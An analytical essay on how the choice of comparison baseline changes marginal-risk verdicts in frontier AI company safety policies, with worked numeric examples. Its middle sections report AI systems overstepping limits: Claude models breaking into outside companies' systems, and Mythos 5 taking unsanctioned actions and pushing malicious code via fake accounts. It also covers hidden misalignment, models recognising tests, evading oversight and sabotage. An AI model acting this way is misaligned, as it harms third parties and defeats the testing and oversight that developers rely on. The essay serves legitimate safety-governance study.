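# Choosing the comparison baseline for incremental AI safety claims

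## What a comparison baseline is and how it changes the verdict

In AI risk assessment, a comparison baseline is the model or state of the world with which a developer compares the risk of a new model. Developers must decide whether to release each new model and with what protections. The harms that worry them most include a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help, an attack on critical infrastructure, and a system escaping human control. A developer that cannot show its model is safe outright may instead claim that the model adds little to the risk that already exists. That claim is incomplete until the developer names the baseline, which could be its own last model, a rival's current one, the best model that anyone can download, or a world with no AI at all. The verdict on the same release can reverse depending on which baseline the developer chooses.

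### Why developers argue from differences

Regulators in older industries often limit total risk. The US aviation authority wants any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws on limits like these to ask how AI companies might set their own, and concludes that risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable to decide a release by themselves. There have been few incidents, so the estimates rely on modelling and expert judgement. The worst outcomes are improbable and extreme, which makes them hard to estimate in any field, and engineers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between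 companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on possible attackers and on society's weak points.

Comparing two systems is easier than measuring either one in absolute terms. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that two models can be usefully compared even when nobody knows the absolute probability of harm from either. A tester who doesn't know how many groups want a biological weapon can still put the same virology questions to both models and see which one helps more. The number of would-be attackers is the same in both cases, so uncertainty about it largely cancels out. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system.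 These organisations often can't check either one against the right answers, because outcomes arrive late, cost too much to establish or never become known, so *MARIA* assesses the new system against the old one.

The tester has measured only a difference in what the models can do. To estimate the difference in risk, the tester also needs to know what the comparison left out: how many people would misuse the better model, how skilled they are, and how well prepared their targets are.

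### The terms

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Absolute risk is the total risk from one model or from all models together. Marginal risk is the risk with the new model minus the risk at the chosen baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose. Several baselines fit this definition.

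A capability is a task a model can perform, together with how well it performs it under given conditions. Safeguards are measures that reduce a model's risk: training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering for misuse, limiting who has access, monitoring, and protecting the model's weights from theft. The weights are the parameters a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Two models with equal capabilities can differ widely in residual risk because their safeguards differ.

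An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. After release, its developer cannot recall it, limit access to it or monitor its use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that the residual risk of such a model depends largely on whether its safety training survives further training by other people. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo that safety training.

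A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with one by October 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the steps that members of this industry body, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, usually follow. The developer first tests whether the model has a capability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and then judges whether the residual risk is acceptable. The baseline matters most in this last step, because "acceptable" may mean below a fixed level or no worse than what is already available.

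### Comparing models and comparing worlds

Incremental claims come in two forms that sound alike. One is that model B is no riskier than model A, or r(B) ≤ r(A), where r is the risk of a single model. The other is that adding B to a world that already has A does not raise the total risk, or R(A and B) ≤ R(A), where R is the risk of a whole world. Neither claim follows from the other without further assumptions.

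Suppose a hypothetical medical chatbot, A, gives dangerous advice in 10 of every million conversations, and another, B, does so in 8. B is the safer model. A handles a million conversations a month, so it gives 10 dangerous answers a month. B is then released and draws another million conversations a month from people who had never asked a chatbot a medical question. The total rises to 18 dangerous answers a month, so the world is less safe with both chatbots than it was with A alone.

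If all of B's users had switched from A, the monthly total would have dropped to 8. Comparing the two models is enough to compare the worlds with and without the new one when the new system replaces the old one and takes over the same work. Chen and colleagues designed their method for that situation, and it makes sense there. But when a new model enters the open market, its rivals stay on sale, and their makers couldn't withdraw the open-weight ones even if they wanted to.

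Williams and colleagues expect accident risks in general to grow with the number of people exposed, as in the chatbot case, and they think loss of control is even harder to contain. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same chance could roughly double the probability that at least one escapes. If the two chances are independent, the total is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second model would add less risk if both shared a flaw and failed in the same circumstances, though escaped models might add more if they exchanged code and strategies.

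The two claims are most similar for misuse. An attacker who already has an adequate model may gain nothing from a second one, in which case B adds no risk even if it is just as dangerous as A. This holds only if the attacker knows about A, can use it and gets no extra help from having both.

### The candidate baselines

The oldest baseline is a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains how to use it. The analyst describes a scenario, such as a particular kind of cyberattack, and estimates each step for attackers who have no language model, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement. The analyst then estimates how the figures change when the attackers have one. The difference is the marginal risk. The procedure works less well for loss of control because this risk does not exist without AI, so the marginal risk equals the absolute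 risk.

A similar option is a fixed-date baseline, which keeps the comparison at a stated moment, such as a world with only the AI models of 2023, however the market develops. The Frontier Model Forum says this approach is consistent but raises two objections. A company that holds to an old standard may fall behind competitors that do not, and the baseline gradually becomes inaccurate because threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

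A predecessor baseline is the developer's own earlier model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, used one in 2024 when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A competitor baseline is the set of models that other developers have already deployed, and at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that Williams and colleagues examined refer to it explicitly or implicitly. An open-weight baseline is the most capable models available for download. It is arguably the firmest of the market baselines, since nobody can take those models back. It is also not far below the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of open-weight ones.

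Some assessments use human performance as the baseline. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) compares tender evaluations by a human and an AI system with evaluations by two humans. Across 200 synthetic cases, the inconsistency rate was 0.2% lower for the human and AI system, which is enough to support a claim of "no worse" but hardly one of "better".

### One model, four verdicts

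An invented example shows how much the verdict depends on the baseline. A company scores models on a single scale of residual risk, where a model's score is the risk that it alone would add to a world without AI. The company's previous model scores 4, the strongest open-weight model 7, the new model 8, and the riskiest rival on the market 9. Company policy permits a release that adds no more than 1 point of risk.

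| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Score of the new model | Marginal risk | Verdict (limit +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 8 | +8 | Fails |
| Predecessor | 4 | 8 | +4 | Fails |
| Strongest open-weight model | 7 | 8 | +1 | Passes |
| Riskiest rival | 9 | 8 | −1 | Passes |

The model, the tests and the limit are the same in every row. A company that had not committed to a baseline before testing could look at the results and then pick the row it liked.

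The verdicts also differ in how large an error it would take to reverse them. The pass against the open-weight model is exactly at the limit, so if that model's true risk is half a point lower than estimated, the correct verdict is a failure. The company would have to be wrong by three points to overturn the failure against the predecessor.

The −1 in the last row compares the new model with its riskiest rival, which scores 9 and stays available after the release, so it doesn't show that the release reduces risk. The effect on total risk depends on how the harms combine, which the scores alone don't show. If all the risk comes from attackers who always choose the most dangerous model available, they will keep using the rival's, and the total will stay at 9. If the harms add up, as they did with the chatbots, the new model raises the total from 20 for the three existing models to 28, a marginal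 risk of 8 points. If the company also withdraws its old model on the same day, the increase is 4.

### How the question arose

Marginal risk entered AI policy through the dispute over open-weight models. In early 2024 governments were deciding whether such models needed special rules. Critics warned that the models would help scammers, hackers and makers of biological weapons, and defenders replied that these people already had the internet. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that the two sides were talking past each other because they had not said what the models added. For example, a language model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but much of it is already on the web.

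Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step analysis. The analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The next steps are to present evidence that open models increase the risk, assess how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. When they tried the method themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, where attackers and defenders had long had similar tools. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent, where open models let amateurs produce pictures of specific people.

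Those findings describe the models of early 2024, and some have held up better than others. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers had added safeguards to new models after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. The method has lasted better, but it leaves the choice of baseline open. Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk as the increase beyond "closed foundation models or pre-existing technologies", which are two different baselines. They also allowed for hypothetical ones, such as a world in which the developer offers the same model only through a controlled online service. That flexibility suited their aim of clarifying a debate. They said the framework could not by itself determine whether a model should be released, since it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody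 has yet thought of.

The "or" mattered more once companies began to write release policies. Koessler and colleagues noticed the problem the same year. They thought that where AI worsens an existing danger, a limit on risk should usually apply to the increase AI causes, but that for many AI risks the relevant baseline was unclear. It could be the level of risk without current AI systems or the level with them, and the latter could include the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. They also asked whether a company should count models that its competitors have yet to release, and warned that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

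The industry has not settled the matter since. The Frontier Model Forum called the choice between fixed and moving baselines an open question in June 2025. The workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found developers inconsistent about which kind they were using, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) still lists the lack of clear comparison baselines among the faults of company frameworks. The recent framework by Tse and colleagues is more definite than most. Under it, developers of open-weight models compare a planned release with existing tools and proprietary models. Releases that exceed the closed frontier get the most intensive evaluation, and those well below it get a lighter one. This baseline moves whenever a closed model improves.

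### Points, not percentages

Koessler and colleagues' second condition for using marginal risk is that the increase should be stated in absolute terms. They illustrate this by noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A 5% rise means 50,000 more deaths a year for a cause that kills a million people annually, but only one more every two years for a cause that kills ten, so the percentage alone doesn't show how many more people would die.

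Percentages have a further problem in AI because people disagree about the baseline. The invented model that scores 8 is 100% riskier than its predecessor but about 14% riskier than the strongest open-weight model. Against a world without AI, which scores zero, the percentage is undefined. A percentage limit also allows a larger increase when the baseline is riskier. A 10% limit allows an increase of 0.4 points over the predecessor and 0.9 over the riskiest rival, so a company can add the most risk by comparing itself with the most dangerous model it can find. A limit of 1 point allows the same increase over either model, although the company still has to say which baseline it is using.

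## Comparing a new model with the developer's own previous model

A developer that compares a new model with its previous one already has the old model's test results, risk analysis and months of usage records, so it can often reuse much of its earlier work. Whether it should depends on how much has changed and whether the earlier work was right.

### How developers make the comparison

The developer first chooses a reference model and records how it ran in practice, including who used it and what safeguards it had. The record includes a misuse filter only if the filter was switched on.

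Next, the developer runs the same evaluations on both models under the same conditions. This usually means retesting the old model, because testers learn over time to get more out of a model. Suppose the old model solved 30% of a set of hacking tasks in January, and the new one solves 50% in July with better software tools. If the old model solves 42% with the July tools, then the tools account for 12 points of the 20-point gain and the new model for 8.

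The measured improvement also depends on the test and on which earlier model the developer picks. In 2026 Anthropic compared an internal system it calls Model 2 with Claude Mythos 5. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on a composite index of capability, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, puts at about a month of progress. The gap was much more noticeable on a test of how well the models could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. But the older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% on that test, so using it as the baseline reduces the gap from 12.5 points to 8.

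The developer then lists what has changed in capability, behaviour, safeguards and deployment. The new model may be more willing to deceive users or to take actions nobody asked for. Its safeguards may be stronger or weaker. It may also be deployed differently, for example if it works unattended for days or has access to the company's own code.

The last step is to check which conclusions in the old risk analysis depended on something in that list. For example, a developer might have judged its old model to be of little use to a novice bioweapon maker because the model made mistakes about laboratory work and a filter blocked most dangerous questions. If the new model makes fewer mistakes and has the same filter, the developer can still use its old filter test results, provided the filter works as well on the new model's answers. But it can no longer rely on the model's mistakes, so it needs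 to decide whether the filter is good enough on its own.

A developer can also state in advance which later models an analysis will cover. Anthropic (2025) designed its pilot study of sabotage (a model tampering with the systems or decisions of the organisation that uses it) so that the analysis would carry over to similar later models. It covers Claude Opus 4.1 as well as Opus 4, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic applied its verdict to future models only within a specified scope. Setting the scope early makes it harder for a developer to dismiss an inconvenient change later as too small to matter.

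### When a new analysis is due

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires a full risk report every three to six months rather than with each release. Two events can trigger an extra analysis between reports. The first is the public deployment of a model that Anthropic determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. The second is a determination by Anthropic that a model it runs only internally could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those already analysed, in which case it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

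Under this rule the reference is the most capable model Anthropic has analysed, which need not be the one the new model replaces. A new version can be far better than the last in its product line and still need no separate analysis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the test report released with the model in May, concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In April, by contrast, Anthropic published a risk update for Mythos Preview, in which it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said that work on safeguards would have to speed up.

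Internal models also count when judging whether a new model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. Anthropic has analysed Model 2, which it has no plans to release, so a future public model of equal capability would not meet that threshold. But releasing a model exposes it to people who want to misuse it and who mostly lack access to internal models. Each periodic report must cover every publicly available model, and a system card accompanies each launch, but the full analysis could still arrive months after the model's release.

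Neither trigger applies when a safeguard weakens but the model stays the same. Anthropic says it will track noteworthy changes in its safeguards and generally include them in the next risk report.

The policy also gives no number for "significantly", and the company itself decides what qualifies. Outsiders can assess the same models differently. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Regulators have the same trouble defining terms when they relax requirements for models close to older ones, as the EU does for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

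### The case for this baseline

A developer can test its own models with the safeguards off, examine their training data and read their logs, which it can't do with a rival's models. For example, after Anthropic learned that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests, it searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. It then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that this first pass had flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

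Records of real use also cover situations that no tester thought of. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* treats the continuity between Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models as evidence that Opus 4.6 is not deceiving its evaluators, as a reason to worry less about differences between testing and deployment, and as grounds for trusting the automated tools that evaluate and monitor the model.

There is also a moral argument for comparing a model with its predecessor, which is that the comparison measures choices the developer made and can reverse, such as training a stronger model, loosening a filter or opening access to new users. Competitors' actions don't affect the result, so the developer gets no credit for their carelessness. The hypothetical release that failed against its predecessor would still fail if a competitor removed all its own safeguards the next day. Anthropic does have separate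 commitments that depend on what competitors are doing.

### Earlier models as evidence about a new one

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* uses the company's record to support a harder claim, that a new model does not have a dangerous tendency that nobody has seen. The report's third main claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the two models it covers, Mythos 5 and Model 2. Misalignment here means something inside a model that could affect what the model does and that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains it to follow. It is severe if it could contribute to one of the routes to catastrophe that Anthropic studies, such as corrupting safety research or copying the model's weights to outside computers. It is pervasive if it arises across a wide range of inputs.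 Anthropic assesses separately, and with less confidence, misalignment that appears only in narrow circumstances.

Claim 3.1 is the argument from earlier models. Anthropic trained its earlier, less capable models in similar ways to Mythos 5 and Model 2, so it expects the new models to behave similarly. It saw no severe, pervasive misalignment in the earlier models and believes they could not have hidden it from its checks. It therefore judges such misalignment unlikely in the new models.

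Anthropic supports the same conclusion with three other arguments, based on experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, on how it trained the new models, and on direct tests of the new models' behaviour. It gives the argument from earlier models as much weight as the direct tests, judging that each makes hidden misalignment "unlikely". In its view, the other two arguments each make it "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely".

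Combining the arguments strengthens the case only to the extent that they could fail independently. The argument from earlier models and the direct tests both depend on the assumption that Claude models have little ability to evade oversight. Anthropic states this assumption as its first main claim and acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail without it.

A previous model's clean record is weaker evidence of safety if the developer's checks are likely to miss hidden misalignment. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its training method produces hidden misalignment, and that its checks would catch the problem 80% of the time. After a clean record, the chance falls to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2%. If the models can hide well enough that the checks would catch the problem only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about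 8%. A longer record may not help much. Five clean models in a row would bring the 2% down to less than 0.01% if the checks had an independent 80% chance of catching the problem in each. But if any blind spot that hid the problem in one model also hid it in the other four, the chance would stay at about 2%.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to outside systems. In August it found a fourth, which its first search had missed. This one dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The February report, whose main subject was Opus 4.6, therefore relied on an incomplete record, because nobody knew about the incident at the time. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had failed to notice about 141,000 test runs in which a model had unintended internet access, and asks whether it would notice misalignment.

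That is a fair reason to trust the record less, but it is far from refuting claim 3.1. Pervasive misalignment should leave traces in many transcripts, which makes it much easier to find than four break-ins. Mowshowitz accepts that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, assuming Model 2 resembles other Claude models. He also agrees with the first two steps under 3.1, but fears that Anthropic reads too much into the third.

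METR reviewed this part of the August report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sums up the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. The review gives claim 3.1 limited support because the reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its account of earlier models, but could not independently check whether that account was complete.

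Despite its good experience with earlier models, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the company attributed the change to the recent security incidents.

### If nobody showed the old model to be safe

A predecessor comparison can be accurate and still give false comfort, because the old model may have been more dangerous than its developer believed. The August report contains an example. Anthropic runs filters, which it calls classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where it collects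 human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find a dangerous conversation later without going back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors had vetted these workers, and Anthropic conceded that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors. Anthropic had another Claude model review everything the workers had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. The review found far less dangerous traffic than the gap could have let through. Still, Anthropic raised its February assessment of this risk from "very low but not negligible" to "low".

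A comparison between two Claude models from those eleven months would have missed the problem, because both were supposed to have the filters and both ran without them on the feedback platforms. The new model's estimated risk is r(new) = r(old) + Δ, where Δ is the measured difference. If the developer puts r(old) at 4 points when it is really 6, the estimate of r(new) is also 2 points too low, even if Δ is exactly right. A comparison cancels out whatever the two models share, which helps when the number of would-be attackers is unknown but also hides a safeguard that is broken in both models.

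Assessing absolute risk as well is the usual answer to this problem, but it does not guarantee a correct verdict. Anthropic's policy requires an estimate of the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat, yet Anthropic later had to correct the verdict in its February report, which was that kind of assessment. A check that the filters were running on every route to the model would have helped. A developer that wants to carry old conclusions forward needs to repeat such checks on the old model's safeguards as well as test the new model's abilities.

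The safety claim for a baseline model can also be correct but inadequately supported. METR (2026) found in May that the February report had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. METR's later review agreed that this risk was low even for the stronger models of July, so the February models were probably safe enough in this respect. But a developer that had relied on the February rating would have been relying on an argument that its own reviewer thought too weak.

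### Careless developers and new ones

Using a developer's previous model as the baseline allows more risk from developers with worse records. Suppose two companies each allow a model's risk score to rise by 1 point per release. If the careful company's previous model scored 4, its next model may score up to 5. If the careless company's previous model scored 9, its next may score up to 10, which is twice the risk. Making a model safer also makes the developer's next release harder, because it lowers the limit that release has to meet.

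Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. A successor that did so in 6 of 43 runs would be an improvement, but few people would call it safe.

One remedy is to score the old model as if it had the safeguards its developer promised. Anthropic's baseline for biological misuse would then be a model with working filters on every platform, and running the next model without them would count as an increase in risk. This stops developers from benefiting from their own lapses, but it does not help when a developer promised very little. That case requires an upper limit on absolute risk, which a comparison with the previous model cannot provide. The limit would also catch a series of small increases that each pass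 the comparison individually.

A new company has no previous model to compare against. It could use another developer's model, but it would lack the access and usage records that make a developer's own previous model an attractive baseline. A full analysis of its first release seems more natural. A rule like Anthropic's would in effect require this, since a company that has analysed nothing has no earlier analysis to rely on. This is a greater burden for newcomers than for established firms, which can reuse old work, but those firms also had to do a first analysis at some point. The same reasoning applies to an established company that changes its training methods completely, because it has little reason to expect the new model to behave like its previous one.

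### Whether a weaker model's record carries over

Even an honest and complete record may be of little use in predicting how a much stronger model will behave, because it can't show how a model would use an ability it lacked. According to SiliconANGLE, Mythos Preview, in April 2026, was the first language model that could find severe software vulnerabilities in large numbers without human help. Years of good behaviour by models without that skill are weak evidence about one that has it. Among the limitations of its August assessment, Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

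A previous model's record is better evidence about a new model when the step between them is small. Anthropic says the step from Mythos 5 to Model 2 was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, so claim 3.1 is more persuasive for Model 2 if the reference is another Mythos model. But Mythos Preview had been out for only about three months when the August report's coverage ended in mid-July, and the models with longer records were less like Model 2. While capabilities rise this quickly, a developer won't have a long record for any model that is close to its new one.

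A test may also measure something different in a stronger model. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the newer models could tell that they were in a test. If test recognition explains the improvement, the lower rate of bad behaviour is weak evidence of how the newer models would act in real use, even though both generations faced the same tasks. A developer can reduce this problem by making its tests more realistic and by comparing how often each model recognises them as tests. If the new model recognises tests much more often, a drop in bad behaviour is not enough to show that it is safer than the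 old one.

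## Comparing a new model with competitors' deployed models

A competitor baseline compares a new model with models that other companies already offer, which a predecessor baseline leaves out. Some companies allow themselves to relax their safeguards when a rival offers a comparable model with weaker ones, and some promise to match a rival whose safeguards are better. Because developers vary in how careful they are, a company's choice of rival can determine whether its standard goes up or down.

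### OpenAI's rule for relaxing safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two capability levels each for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI will not deploy it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level could create new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards even during development.

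A short section on marginal risk deals with rivals. It applies if another developer builds or releases a system at either level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that such a system could significantly raise the risk to the world and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. It may then change the safeguards it requires in that area, but only on these conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
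2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival can still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 65% and still be ahead, although seven times as many dangerous requests would get through. The main constraint is therefore the condition that overall risk not meaningfully increase, but OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase.

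The rule is also broader than OpenAI's public summary of it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the policy, mentions only a developer that releases a high-risk system, but the policy also covers one that has developed such a system without releasing it. A terrorist can't use a rival's unreleased model unless someone steals or leaks it, so OpenAI would struggle to show that relaxing its own misuse filters in response wouldn't raise the overall risk.

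OpenAI also considers competitors' models in its ordinary release decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Among other factors, the group considers the baseline risk from other developers' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with public evidence of how those developers protect them. OpenAI does not require itself to acknowledge this step publicly, so a competitor's weak safeguards could lead to a more lenient decision without any announcement.

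A rival's release can't change whether OpenAI counts a model as dangerous, at least at the High level for biological and chemical weapons. At that level, OpenAI considers how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. It therefore uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model needs safeguards, but may use a different one to decide how strong they have to be.

OpenAI has since added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. Its sections on accepting risk and choosing safeguards contain no rule about competitors, but OpenAI says it will keep using the older policy too, so the 2025 rule remains in effect. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards under that rule, it would still have to satisfy the newer policy, under which it does not deploy a covered model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

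In October 2025, Williams and colleagues treated adjustments of this kind as a possibility and cited no company that had made one. If OpenAI follows its own conditions, the public will learn of any case in which it uses the rule.

### Checking a rival's model

A company that wants to rely on a rival's weaker safeguards has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability and that its safeguards are in fact weaker. Williams and colleagues expect companies to make mistakes about both.

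Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company assessing a rival's model may have only a press release or a test report that uses different methods, and the rival may have exaggerated. Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. A company may keep some of them secret so that attackers can't plan around them, and two companies can get equivalent protection from different techniques. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they have little to compare a rival's against.

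The dangerous errors are overestimating what the rival's model can do and underestimating its protections, because either one makes a company's case for relaxing its own safeguards look stronger than it is. Commercial pressure encourages both errors. Suppose a company is 80% sure that the rival's model has crossed the threshold and 80% sure that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are right is 64%, so the company would have a 36% chance of relaxing its safeguards on a false premise.

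Some of these problems are fixable. OpenAI and Anthropic have already worked together to evaluate each other's models, and a rival that wants others to maintain their standards has a reason to show them its safeguards. A company that got both facts right would still have to show that relaxing its standards would leave the total risk about the same. That depends on how misusers choose between models and on whether the harm grows with the number of users.

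### Four other company policies

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also refer to other developers' models, or at least allow for it. Williams and colleagues collected the wording in force in October 2025.

| Company | How other models enter the policy | What they can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The company may adjust security levels if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security | How well it protects the model's weights |
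| Meta (February 2025) | A model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Whether the model counts as critically dangerous |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | The company considers the "marginal capability uplift" over available tools and information, including open-weight models | Which capability level the model reaches |
| Amazon (February 2025) | The company looks for material uplift beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models | Whether the model crosses a threshold |

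Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 policy that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but still held that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry uses them.

OpenAI's rule affects the safeguards on a model that the company has already classed as dangerous, so the company has to admit that it is relaxing them. Under a test like Meta's, a rival's model could keep the new one from being classed as critically dangerous. Suppose two companies release equally capable models, either of which could guide a novice through building a biological weapon. Neither model uniquely enables the attack, because the attacker could use the other. If both companies applied the test this way, neither model would reach the critical threshold, even though the attack would be impossible without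 at least one of them. This follows from the test's wording, but Meta may not apply it this way. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

### How Anthropic changed its mind

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, each with required safeguards, and promised to pause training or delay releases if its safeguards fell behind its models. It defined the levels by comparison with a world that had no other advanced AI systems. It could later move a model to a lower level if, for example, defences against biological weapons improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But it would not count the effects of other companies' language models, because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. Anthropic wrote that if those models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for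 ours to".

It made one exception, for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state expanding its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would then loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make the case for doing so publicly as far as it could.

METR proposed a broader exception the same year. Under its wording, a careful developer could continue if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that what it was doing was no longer safe. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reproduces the proposal. Karnofsky had worked with METR on the idea of responsible scaling policies and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

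Anthropic included an exception of this type in a footnote in October 2024. The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

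OpenAI's rule, which came six months later, is stricter in two ways. OpenAI must assess how relaxing its safeguards would affect overall risk, whereas Anthropic assumed in its footnote that the effect would be small. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. However, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not promise to lobby for regulation.

The footnote disappeared in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of protection for model weights as "currently not possible"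 and likely to need help from the national security community.

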